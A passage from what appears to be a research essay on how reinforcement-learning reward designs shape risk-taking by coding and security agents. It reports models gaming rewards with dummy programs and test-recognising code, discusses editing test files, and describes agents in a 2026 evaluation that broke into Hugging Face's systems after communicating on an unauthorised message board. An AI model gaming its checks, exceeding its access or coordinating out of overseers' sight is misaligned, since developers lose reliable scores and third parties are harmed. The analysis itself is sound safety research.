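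A graded reward can keep the penalty in place, but simply counting all the tests together doesn't work well. If a task has 5 target tests and 500 old ones, an agent that changes nothing already passes 99% of them. *CodeLift* (2026) describes an alternative, which it uses as a baseline for comparison. If f is the fraction of target tests that pass and p the fraction of old tests that pass, the reward is their harmonic mean:

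reward = 2fp / (f + p).

An agent that passes 80% of the target tests and all the old ones earns 0.89. If it passes the same 80% but breaks half the old tests, it earns 0.62. An agent that changes nothing earns 0. The formula is concave, so no fair gamble on the fractions of target and old tests passed raises the average reward. Its one gap is that an agent that passes no target tests earns 0 however many old tests it breaks.

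The difference between these rewards matters most if agents often come close to success. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) examined 83 failed attempts by a model on DeepSWE, a benchmark of repository tasks. In 84% of them, every old test still passed, and the median attempt passed 86% of the target tests. An attempt that passed 86% of the target tests and all the old ones would earn 0 under the pass/fail reward and 0.92 under the harmonic mean. The model made these attempts before its reinforcement learning on such tasks, so they show where an agent can start, not how the reward changes its behavior. They suggest that an agent that is behind often has a lot of working code to lose.

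SWE-RL, which the *100 Days* survey describes, rewards the agent for textual similarity between its change and the one that the software's human developers accepted, without running tests. A deletion that the developers didn't make would normally lower the similarity, so this reward penalises some damage to the code. But it also penalises a correct repair that looks different from theirs.

None of these rewards covers anything outside the repository. An agent could delete other files, use a password it found or send data over the network without changing its score. Developers usually limit such damage by running the agent's code in isolation. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues, for example, ran each program in a container, a sealed-off environment with limits on memory, processing and file access, and stopped any program that printed more than 5 megabytes. Such limits protect the developer's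 computers during training, but a program that they stop earns 0, the same as a harmless wrong answer, so the model has no reason to prefer the harmless failure.

### Which tasks stay in training

The number of tasks on which an agent is behind also depends on which tasks the developer keeps. NVIDIA sampled 64 rollouts for each repair task, removed the tasks that every rollout passed, and randomly discarded 90% of those that none passed. Xiaomi skips problems that all the rollouts pass or all fail, but revisits some easy ones to keep training stable. SWE-Universe also removed tasks that were too easy or too hard.

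This filtering removes many tasks that the model has no chance of passing. It keeps the tasks that the model rarely passes, which are the ones where a pass/fail reward favours risk. For example, NVIDIA's filter keeps a task that the model passes in one rollout out of 64. If that rollout succeeded by a drastic method, the update makes the method more likely.

### Capture-the-flag

In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent tries to break into a practice computer system and find a hidden piece of text, called the flag. The usual score is 1 if the agent submits the flag and 0 otherwise. Researchers often use these exercises to measure hacking ability, and a developer can use the same check as a training reward.

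In a capture-the-flag exercise, an agent that has gained control of half the system earns the same 0 as one that has done nothing. The payoff is therefore convex up to the flag, and an agent that is running out of time loses nothing by trying something reckless. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent found the flag, so crashing the practice server, erasing its logs or attacking a neighbouring machine doesn't change it. A developer can soften the threshold by adding credit for stages, such as finding the weakness and then gaining access. But the score still wouldn't reflect any damage unless the developer measured it.

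### Rubrics with a cut-off

Some tasks, such as medical advice, have no automatic test. Developers can score the answer against a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria. If the answer meets criteria worth a share S of the total weight, the developer can use S itself as the reward or set a cut-off c:

reward = 1 if S is at least c, and 0 otherwise.

If the reward is S itself, the payoff is a straight line. With a cut-off at c, the payoff is convex up to c and flat above it. The medical study that rewarded only 21 of 6,000 answers in effect set the cut-off at the maximum score. With a lower cut-off, such as 0.7, a learner that gives good answers has a margin above the cut-off to protect.

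A rubric can include criteria about harm, but a cut-off often cancels their effect. Suppose dangerous advice lowers S by 0.2 and the cut-off is 0.7. An answer that would otherwise score 0.95 still earns 1, and one that would otherwise score 0.5 earns 0 with or without the advice. The criterion changes the reward only for answers that would otherwise score between 0.7 and 0.9. If the developer subtracted a penalty after applying the cut-off, it would lower the reward for every answer that contains dangerous advice.

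### Preference scores

For writing and general questions, developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. In the usual version, the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))),

where r_A and r_B are the two answers' scores. The developer then uses the score as the reward. It has no built-in threshold, so a model gains nothing by widening the spread of its scores around the same average.

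If the reward were the chance of beating a particular rival answer, gambling would help a model that is behind and hurt one that is ahead, because the chance of winning is an S-shaped function of the score difference. A model whose answer scores 3 points below the rival's wins about 5% of the time. A gamble that raises or lowers its score by 3 points with equal probability would increase that to about 25%. For a model whose answer is 3 points ahead, the same gamble would reduce the chance of winning from 95% to 75%.

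DeepSeek used two reward models for the general part of R1's training. It trained one for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers compared by another language model, and one for safety on 106,000 prompts with answers labelled safe or unsafe. The safety model penalized some harmful text. But each general prompt belonged to either the helpfulness set or the safety set, and only the matching model scored the answer. Harmful advice in reply to an ordinary question therefore lowered the reward only as much as the helpfulness model happened to mark it down. DeepSeek used the reward models only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training could lead R1 to exploit their errors.

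### Rewarding the best of several attempts

Users sometimes ask a model for several answers and keep the best one. The standard measure for this is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For graded rewards, the corresponding measure is the expected reward of the best attempt.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, trained models on an objective between the average and the best attempt. It has the same exponential form as the risk-sensitive objective discussed earlier:

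objective = (1/β) × log(average of exp(β × reward)).

As β grows from 0, the objective moves from the average reward towards the highest reward the model can achieve. The aim was to make the model explore, because a language model starts training with a strong tendency to repeat a few familiar solutions.

With a pass/fail reward, this objective still favours the method most likely to pass, but it changes how much the model learns from each task. Under the ordinary update, a success on a task that 1 in 16 rollouts passes counts about 1.9 times as much as a success on a task that half the rollouts pass. With β set to 4, it counts about 12 times as much. Training therefore concentrates on tasks where the model is behind. With some other methods for improving pass@k, the model stops learning from a task entirely once it passes often enough.

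Even when partial credit has removed the incentive to gamble, the training objective can restore it. With the pass-rate reward and a β of 4, the certain fix is worth 0.8 and the rewrite about 0.46, but the rewrite is worth more once β exceeds about 11.5. Rewarding the best of several attempts also encourages some gambling. With four attempts, the agent does best by trying the rewrite about a third of the time, which raises the expected best result from 0.80 to 0.82. Jiang and colleagues trained on mathematics, so their experiments didn't test this case.

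An objective based on the best attempt leaves out the damage done by the other attempts, as does the average of the best outcomes, so it suits only agents that work on copies.

In *RiskPO*, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also wanted more exploration, but their objective avoids risk. They group questions into bundles and score each bundle by its number of correct answers. The objective gives extra weight to the lowest-scoring bundles and ignores improvements among the highest-scoring ones. Suppose improvements count double for scores below 3 and count for nothing above 7. Then going from 1 correct answer to 2 is worth 2 points, going from 4 to 5 is worth 1, and going from 8 to 9 is worth nothing.

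This payoff is concave, so the model gains nothing by making its bundle scores more variable. But each question in the bundle is still pass/fail, and a better chance of answering one correctly never lowers the bundle's expected payoff. The best method for any single hard question is therefore still the one most likely to pass, regardless of any damage it may do.

### Progress bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

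When rewards are rare, developers can also give an agent bonuses for progress, but these can have side effects. In one early experiment, an agent learning to ride a bicycle earned a bonus for moving towards its goal but was not penalised for moving away, so it learned to ride in circles.

In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell showed how to avoid this. The developer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives

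bonus = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the same delay factor as before. A step forward earns a bonus, and a step back costs as much as the agent gained. The potential is zero once the task ends, so the agent gives back whatever it has accumulated. Ng, Harada and Russell proved that these bonuses never change which policy is best. They also proved that any other bonus based on the same information will change the best policy in some problems.

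Suppose the coding agent starts with five of ten tests passing. The potential is the fraction of tests that currently pass, γ is 1, and the final reward is the all-tests reward.

| | Modest fix | Rewrite succeeds (10%) | Rewrite fails (90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonuses while working | +0.3 | −0.5 + 1.0 = +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bonus on finishing | −0.8 | −1.0 | 0 |
| All-tests reward | 0 | +1.0 | 0 |
| Total | −0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 |

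The rewrite's average total is −0.4, which is 0.1 more than the fix earns. The gap was the same without the bonuses. The bonuses add up to minus the starting potential whatever the agent does, so they can't make the fix earn more than the rewrite. They also don't penalize damage.

If the developer let the agent keep its progress at the end, the fix would earn 0.3 and the rewrite −0.3 on average. The agent should then choose the fix, but only because the developer has in effect added a pass-rate reward to the final all-tests reward.

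Potential-based bonuses can still speed up learning, because the agent gets earlier feedback on which steps were useful. *SWE-MILE* (2026) applies "potential-induced milestone credit" to long software tasks. The benefit depends on the training algorithm giving credit to individual steps. If the algorithm scores only complete rollouts, every rollout on a task gets the same total bonus, and subtracting the group's average removes it. With step-level credit, the agent may simply learn the best policy sooner, including any gamble that the threshold makes optimal.

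### The designs compared

The table gives the range of performance over which each payoff is convex, which is where a gamble can help.

| Design | Where the payoff is convex | Damage that lowers the reward | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact answer | All progress short of the right answer | None | *DeepSeek-R1*, *MiMo* |
| All-tests | From no tests to all of them | Failed tests, but only if the agent would otherwise pass | DeepCoder, Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues |
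| Pass-rate | Nowhere, because it is a straight line | Each failed test | PRIME, *MAS-OPD* |
| Pass-rate plus a bonus | From no tests to all, with a jump at the last | Each failed test, and the last one most | *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* |
| Strict difficulty levels | Up to each level's last test | Failed tests, especially easy ones | Tested in *MiMo* |
| Difficulty weights | Where hard tests come after easy ones | Failed tests, by weight | *Beyond Binary*, tested by Li and colleagues |
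| Stages for running and printing | Before the program prints anything | Failed tests and risky code | Sijwali and Saha |
| Software repair, pass/fail | All progress short of a full repair | Broken old code, but only if the agent would otherwise pass | *SWE-Universe* |
| Software repair, harmonic mean | Nowhere | Broken old code, once a target test passes | A baseline in *CodeLift* |
| Similarity to the accepted change | No threshold at passing the tests | Edits that the human developers didn't make | SWE-RL |
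| Capture-the-flag | All progress short of the flag | None | Common in security evaluations |
| Rubric with a cut-off | Up to the cut-off | Listed harms, but only near the cut-off | The medical question study |
| Preference score | Nowhere in the score itself | Whatever the reward model marks down | *DeepSeek-R1* |
| Between average and best attempt | Everywhere, for graded rewards | None beyond the underlying reward | Jiang and colleagues |
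| Risk-averse bundles | Nowhere in the bundle score, but each question is pass/fail | None beyond the underlying reward | Ren and colleagues |

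## What training experiments and incident reports show

The reward formula determines which policy earns the most, but a model has to find that policy by sampling during training and may fail to find it. Several experiments compare rewarding a model only when it passes every test with giving partial credit, but the researchers counted how many problems the models solved and didn't measure risk-taking. Incident reports describe agents that did real damage, but outsiders don't know how developers rewarded those agents in training.

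### What a model learns from rare successes

Because a pass/fail reward teaches nothing when every rollout on a task fails, a model can learn to gamble when it is behind only if some of its gambles succeed during training. When one does succeed, the size of the update depends on the algorithm. Li and colleagues used two common ones. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) subtracts the average reward of the other fifteen rollouts and doesn't divide. If k of sixteen rollouts pass, GRPO gives each success a weight of √((16 − k)/k) and each failure a weight of −√(k/(16 − k)):

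| Rollouts that pass | Weight of each success | Weight of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

When only one rollout passes a task, that success gets almost four times the weight of a success on a task that half the rollouts pass. Under RLOO, the two weights are 1 and 0.53, so the lone success gets less than twice the weight.

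For example, suppose that the modest fix never passes a task, that the rewrite passes 10% of the time, and that the model tries the rewrite in one rollout out of sixteen. About 9.5% of groups then contain a success. In those groups, the successful rewrite gets a weight of +3.87 and every other rollout, including the modest fixes, gets −0.26. In the other 90.5% of groups, every weight is zero, so failed rewrites there are not penalized. As the model tries the rewrite more often, more groups contain a success, reaching 56% once half its rollouts are rewrites.

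With partial credit, the model learns to avoid the rewrite, starting with its first failure. Suppose the reward is the pass rate, and fifteen rollouts make the fix and earn 0.8 while one tries the rewrite. If the rewrite breaks the program, it earns 0, and GRPO gives it a weight of −3.87.

Dividing by the standard deviation also distorts the comparison. A successful rewrite earns 1, only 0.2 more than the others, but its weight is +3.87 because the size of the gap cancels out when a group contains only two different rewards. So while rewrites are rare, GRPO pushes the model towards them if they succeed more than half the time, even though they earn a higher average reward only if they succeed more than 80% of the time. With RLOO the weights are +0.2 and −0.8, which gives the correct break-even point of 80%. The distortion fades as rewrites become more common, because groups then contain three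 different rewards. A developer who switches to partial credit to discourage gambling may therefore still see some gambling because of the algorithm.

### How rare a success can be

Training can start from very few successes. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues trained Alibaba's small model Qwen 3 4B to write Fortran programs with the all-tests reward. Before training, the model wrote 32 programs for each of the 5,369 training problems, and only 158 of them (0.09%) passed. At least 97% of the groups of 32 therefore contained no passing program. The reward stayed at zero for the first several training steps. Yet over the full run 6.64% of the programs passed, about 11,400, and the model's score on a separate benchmark rose from about 0% to 15%.

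This suggests that a model could also learn to take a gamble that succeeds once in a thousand attempts. But the early Fortran successes taught the model things that helped on every later problem, such as how to read input correctly, whereas a lucky guess doesn't make the next guess more likely to succeed. The same training failed to improve two smaller models, Qwen 3 1.7B and Llama 3.2 3B, perhaps because the problems were too hard for them.

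### The all-tests reward against the pass-rate reward

Li and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of the two rewards. They trained three models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, of which only the first two reason at length before they answer. Each training run used 3,521 programming problems and lasted 768 steps, with 64 problems per step. Only the reward differed between paired runs. They measured pass@1 and pass@16 on 403 new problems, counting a program as a success if it passed every test.

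| Model | Algorithm | Pass@1, all-tests | Pass@1, pass-rate | Pass@16, all-tests | Pass@16, pass-rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward gave no reliable gain. Pass@1 was about the same in three comparisons and 2.2 points lower in the fourth, and pass@16 was about two points lower in all four. With GRPO on the DeepSeek model, the pass-rate reward was clearly ahead early in training, but the lead disappeared. With RLOO, the lead was much smaller from the start.

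Two variations on partial credit did no better on the DeepSeek model. Giving harder tests more weight produced a pass@1 of 40.4% and a pass@16 of 55.3%. Switching from the pass-rate reward to the all-tests reward after a third of the training produced 40.6% and 57.8%, almost exactly the all-tests result.

The two rewards also led the DeepSeek model to solve nearly the same problems. On the training set, the two versions trained with GRPO had the same result on 97% of problems, counting a problem as solved if any of sixteen programs passed. On the test set, only the all-tests version solved 15 of the problems, and only the pass-rate version solved 8 others. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a fifth of the time.

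The pass-rate reward might have lowered pass@16 by discouraging long shots. A model that sticks to programs that reliably pass eight tests out of ten would sometimes miss the unlikely program that passes all ten. But the difference is small, and the pass-rate reward could also have lowered pass@16 by teaching worse approaches, for which Li and colleagues have separate evidence. Their data could help distinguish these explanations. If the all-tests reward teaches risk-taking, programs from the all-tests version should pass fewer tests on average, with more variation, on the 774 training problems that neither version solved.

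### Why partial credit can point the wrong way

Li and colleagues first confirmed that the pass-rate reward gave the model more information. Among groups whose rewards were not all identical, 77.5% contained at least three different rewards, and 47.2% of the individual rewards lay strictly between 0 and 1.

They then tested whether this information pointed towards correct programs. They took 392 problems on which all sixteen programs from an early version of the model had failed. The all-tests reward gave the model nothing to learn from on these problems, so the pass-rate reward had its best chance to help there. They obtained a correct program for each problem from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, made one small update using the pass-rate rewards, and measured whether the correct program became more likely. On average its probability barely changed. When they added a reworded version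 of the correct program to the group, the update did make the original more likely.

Updating on one program at a time showed that this happened because some failed programs in a group pushed the model towards the correct one and others pushed it away, and their effects largely cancelled out.

To find the cause, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 compare each failed program with the correct one. It sorted the failures into programs that needed only a small repair and programs with a fundamentally worse approach, such as the wrong algorithm, a trick that fits the given tests, or a method too slow to finish. The earlier grid program belongs to the second group.

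Of the 392 problems, 318 had both failed programs with a worse approach and failed programs that needed a small repair. In 116 of those 318 (36.5%), the best-scoring program with a worse approach passed more tests than the best-scoring program that needed a small repair. In 225 of all 392 problems (57.4%), the update made at least one program with a worse approach more likely and at least one nearly correct program less likely.

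These figures depend on the AI judge. Li and colleagues repeated the analysis with different instructions and with GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, as a second judge. The share of problems on which a worse approach scored highest stayed between 28.8% and 37.4%. The share with conflicting updates varied much more, falling to between 21.5% and 26.6% with GPT-5.4 and to 21.7% with DeepSeek-R1 under a stricter definition. The conflict is common either way, but the estimate of "more than half of problems" is probably too high.

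The experiments used short Python problems from programming contests, and Li and colleagues didn't tune the training separately for each reward. They note that the results might differ for agents working on real software. A contest program that passes eight of ten tests may use the wrong approach, while a repair to a large program that passes eight of ten target tests has probably fixed something, so partial credit could be more useful for training those agents.

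### Collecting partial credit with dummy programs

Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues measured the effect of the 0.2 credit for wrong answers, which they later dropped. They trained Qwen 3 4B to write Lua programs in two runs with this credit and compared the results with a model rewarded only for passing every test. The table shows the chance that one program passes every test.

| Test problems | All-tests reward | With 0.2 credit, first run | With 0.2 credit, second run |
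|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out Codeforces problems | 24.8% | 13.3% | 15.6% |
| LiveCodeBench problems | 23.0% | 18.6% | 20.2% |

Partial credit lowered the models' scores by about ten percentage points on the Codeforces problems, which resemble the training problems. The gap on LiveCodeBench is less convincing, because other runs with the ordinary reward scored between 19.9% and 23.0%.

During training, the reward from partial credit grew faster than the reward from full passes. In many answers, the model called its work a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing "0".

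A dummy program earns 0.2 every time. An honest attempt that passes with probability p and crashes with probability c earns p + 0.2 × (1 − p − c) on average, which is more than 0.2 only if p is greater than c/4. If a model's honest programs crash 40% of the time, it does better with a dummy on every problem that it has less than a 10% chance of solving. Before training, Qwen 3 4B solved about 11% of the LiveCodeBench problems in Lua, so there were probably many such problems.

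This result is some of the better evidence that a model in training responds to the shape of its reward. Models that were likely to fail chose a small, certain reward over a larger but unlikely one, as the theory predicts when the reward gives credit for a safe option. The safe option was worthless to the user. But the dummy programs could have appeared even if the all-tests model wasn't gambling, so the experiment shows only how models respond when partial credit is available. Two runs in one language with one small model are also a narrow basis for a general claim.

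### What partial credit costs

Replacing the all-tests reward lowers performance more when a model can easily earn partial points without making progress. In Li and colleagues' experiments, switching to the pass-rate reward lowered performance by between zero and about two percentage points. Giving credit for programs that merely run lowered it far more, because a model could earn that credit on every problem by printing a constant.

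Li and colleagues' two-point loss would be worth accepting if partial credit stopped an agent from taking destructive risks. None of these experiments shows that it does, because contest programs run in isolation, where a reckless method has nothing to damage. The experiments do rule out the argument that partial credit makes models solve more problems. In this setting, a developer would have to adopt it for its effect on failed attempts.

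### Learners that drift towards safe options

Learning from experience can push a learner towards safe options. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove once and afterwards avoided cold ones too. They suggest that people and organisations that seem to dislike risk by nature may have learned to avoid it.

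The effect arises because a learner who overestimates a risky option keeps choosing it and discovers the mistake, while one who underestimates it stops choosing it and never finds out. Suppose one option always gives a reward of 0 and another gives +1 or −1 with equal probability. If learners drop the risky option as soon as its average reward falls below 0, about 25% are still choosing it after ten tries and about 8% after a hundred, although both options have the same expected reward.

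This can happen even if the learner never abandons an option completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners who sample an option less often when they think it is worse. A language model is closer to this case, because an update lowers the probability of a method without ruling it out.

Niv and colleagues (2002) found the same tendency in simulated bumblebees. Simple reinforcement learning led the bees to avoid flowers with variable amounts of nectar, although nothing in the simulation made a steady supply more valuable. This is another reason to doubt that animals always avoid variance to protect themselves against starvation.

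Haupt and Narayanan (2022), in *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms*, prove a version of this result for ε-greedy, a standard algorithm. It usually picks the option with the best average payoff so far, but with a small probability ε it picks at random. When one option has a fixed payoff and the payoffs of the others are spread symmetrically around averages no higher than that, the chance of choosing the fixed option approaches 100%, provided ε shrinks towards zero slowly enough. This is true even when a risky option has the same average.

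In simulations, the algorithm favoured the safe option for a long time even when the risky one was better on average. The risky option gave rewards between −1 and 1.2, while the safe one always gave 0. This happens because the algorithm's estimate for the risky option changes quickly while it is high, since the algorithm keeps choosing that option, and slowly while it is low, so the estimate is low most of the time.

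Haupt and Narayanan describe two corrections. The first divides each payoff by the square root of the probability that the algorithm would choose that option at the time, which gives more weight to payoffs from unlikely choices. This removes the bias when there are only two options and the algorithm explores enough. In their simulations, dividing by the probability itself, which is the usual way to make such an estimate unbiased, made the algorithm seek risk. The second correction adds a bonus to the estimate of any option that the algorithm has rarely tried, and it works for any number of options.

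### When learned caution applies to a pass/fail reward

Through the hot stove effect, an agent learns to avoid a risky option only if that option sometimes does visibly worse than the safe one. An agent that is behind under a pass/fail reward may never see that happen. If the modest fix always earns 0, a failed rewrite earns the same, so no run of bad luck can make the rewrite look worse than the fix. The agent then does not learn caution in the situation where the theory most clearly recommends gambling.

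A learner can still end up cautious if the careful method occasionally passes. In the earlier bell-curve example with a threshold of 65, the risky method passed 22.7% of the time and the careful method 15.9%. A learner that tries each method five times has a 16% chance of seeing the careful method pass at least once and the risky one never. If it then settles on whichever has passed more often, it will choose the careful method even though the risky one is more likely to pass.

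Partial credit makes learners more cautious. Under the pass-rate reward, a failed rewrite earns 0 and the fix earns 0.8, so one failure is enough to put a learner off rewriting. This helps when the rewrite has a 10% chance of success, but it could also put a learner off a rewrite that succeeds 90% of the time.

Haupt and Narayanan's theorem about ε-greedy doesn't cover the training of language models. ε-greedy keeps a separate average reward for each option, while GRPO and RLOO compare a fresh group of rollouts at every step and adjust probabilities directly. A similar effect can still occur, because a method that the model has almost stopped using rarely appears in a group, so it is rarely rewarded even if it works.

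### Drifting towards familiar answers

Jiang and colleagues found that training with a pass/fail reward can narrow what a model tries. They trained five models on mathematics problems with GRPO. Several were less likely after training than before to solve a problem at least once in more than 256 attempts. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B showed this loss with far fewer attempts. Training raised its chance of solving a problem in one attempt from 9.9% to 11.8%, averaged over six benchmarks, but lowered its chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts from 27.9% to 21.0%.

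Jiang and colleagues attribute this to the strong preferences a model has when training starts. An ordinary update gives each option weight in proportion to how often the model already chooses it, so a common option that is better than average can gain so much probability that a rarer, better option loses some. In their small test with 100 options, a learner that started near an option worth 0.6 stayed there under the ordinary objective, although another option was worth 1. With their risk-seeking objective and a β of at least 4, it moved to the better option.

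The risk-seeking objective also raised the chance of at least one success in 32 attempts by about four percentage points on average compared with ordinary GRPO. But variety across attempts is different from risk within an attempt. A model that tries the same reckless rewrite in all sixteen rollouts shows little variety, yet it gambles every time. When training narrows a model's habits, the model is less likely to discover a gamble that it rarely tries. If it already gambles often and sometimes succeeds, the same narrowing would strengthen the habit.

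### An experiment that varies only how far behind the agent is

Li and colleagues changed the reward but didn't control how far the model was from passing. A direct test would need to vary both. A researcher could give a model programs that each fail ten tests, along with two repair tools. The patching tool would always make eight tests pass. The rewriting tool's result would be drawn at random, with a 30% chance that all ten tests pass and a 70% chance that none do. Each task would have a pass mark between five and ten tests, also drawn at random.

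One copy of the model would train with a reward of 1 for reaching the pass mark and 0 otherwise, and another with a reward equal to the fraction of tests passed. Both would use the same starting model, algorithm, number of steps and tasks, with the same pass marks in the instructions. The researcher would repeat each run several times to measure chance variation.

| Pass mark | Patch, pass/fail reward | Rewrite, pass/fail reward | Best choice, pass/fail reward | Best choice, pass-rate reward |
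|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 | 1 | 0.3 | Patch | Patch |
| 9 or 10 | 0 | 0.3 | Rewrite | Patch |

If training instils the policy the theory recommends, the model with pass/fail rewards should switch to rewriting when the pass mark rises from eight to nine, and the other model should keep patching. If the first model rewrites at every pass mark, training has made it reckless in general. If neither rewrites, either the first model's learned caution was too strong or it saw too few successful rewrites to learn from. The researcher could tell which by counting the successful rewrites. A model that starts out rewriting in one rollout out of sixteen should have at least one success in about a quarter of the groups with a pass mark of nine or ten.

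The success rate is set at 30%, below 50%, so that GRPO's division by the standard deviation can't make rewriting attractive under the pass-rate reward. The model would have to be unable to edit the tests, since otherwise it would need neither tool. The rewriting tool could also overwrite a file that no test reads, so that the researcher could measure whether damage the reward doesn't penalize increases as the model gambles more.

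### Gaming a test is different from gambling

An agent that can't pass a test honestly may cheat, for example by editing the test file or by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and prints the expected answers. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues' models wrote such programs when they were given partial credit for passing the tests shown in the problem statement.

A report that an agent cheated on a test isn't evidence that the agent prefers risk. An agent that seeks variance accepts a wider spread of results for a small chance of success, whereas gaming a test, for example by editing it, directly raises the chance of passing and can make passing almost certain.

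The shape of the reward can still affect how much an agent gains by cheating. Suppose a developer catches cheating with probability d and then gives a reward of 0, so that cheating earns 1 − d on average. An honest fix that passes eight of ten tests earns 0 under the all-tests reward and 0.8 under the pass-rate reward. Cheating therefore earns more on average whenever d is below 100% under the all-tests reward, but only when d is below 20% under the pass-rate reward. A threshold gives an agent that is behind more reason to cheat, but partial credit doesn't eliminate the incentive.

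### What the incident reports can't identify

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a separate investigation the same month, which found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack after communicating through a message board they weren't supposed to have.

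METR judged that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. That is closer to gaming a test than to gambling, because knowing how the scorer works directly raises the chance of a good score. The attack also caused harm outside the evaluation, which a score based only on success at the assigned task would not penalize.

To attribute the attack to a pass/fail threshold, an investigator would need to know whether the agents were behind when they started it, and whether agents that expected to succeed behaved differently. They would also need to compare these agents with others trained on a different reward but otherwise the same. An agent rewarded in proportion to its score would also have had a reason to attack if doing so could raise its score and the reward didn't take the break-in into account. The reward used during the evaluation may not be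 the relevant one, because the agents' habits came from earlier training, and OpenAI hasn't published the reward formulas for that training.

The 700 agents exchanged messages, so one agent's idea could spread to the others, and their choices are far from 700 independent pieces of evidence. Incident reports also tend to cover cases that someone noticed, so they leave out agents that were behind and gave up, as well as gambles that did no visible harm.

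Evaluation scores can also omit how badly a model fails. In June 2026, METR reported the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and cautioned that the figures weren't robust. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Each attempt counts as a success or a failure, so two models with the same time horizon could fail in different ways, one by stopping with most of the work intact and the other by wrecking it.
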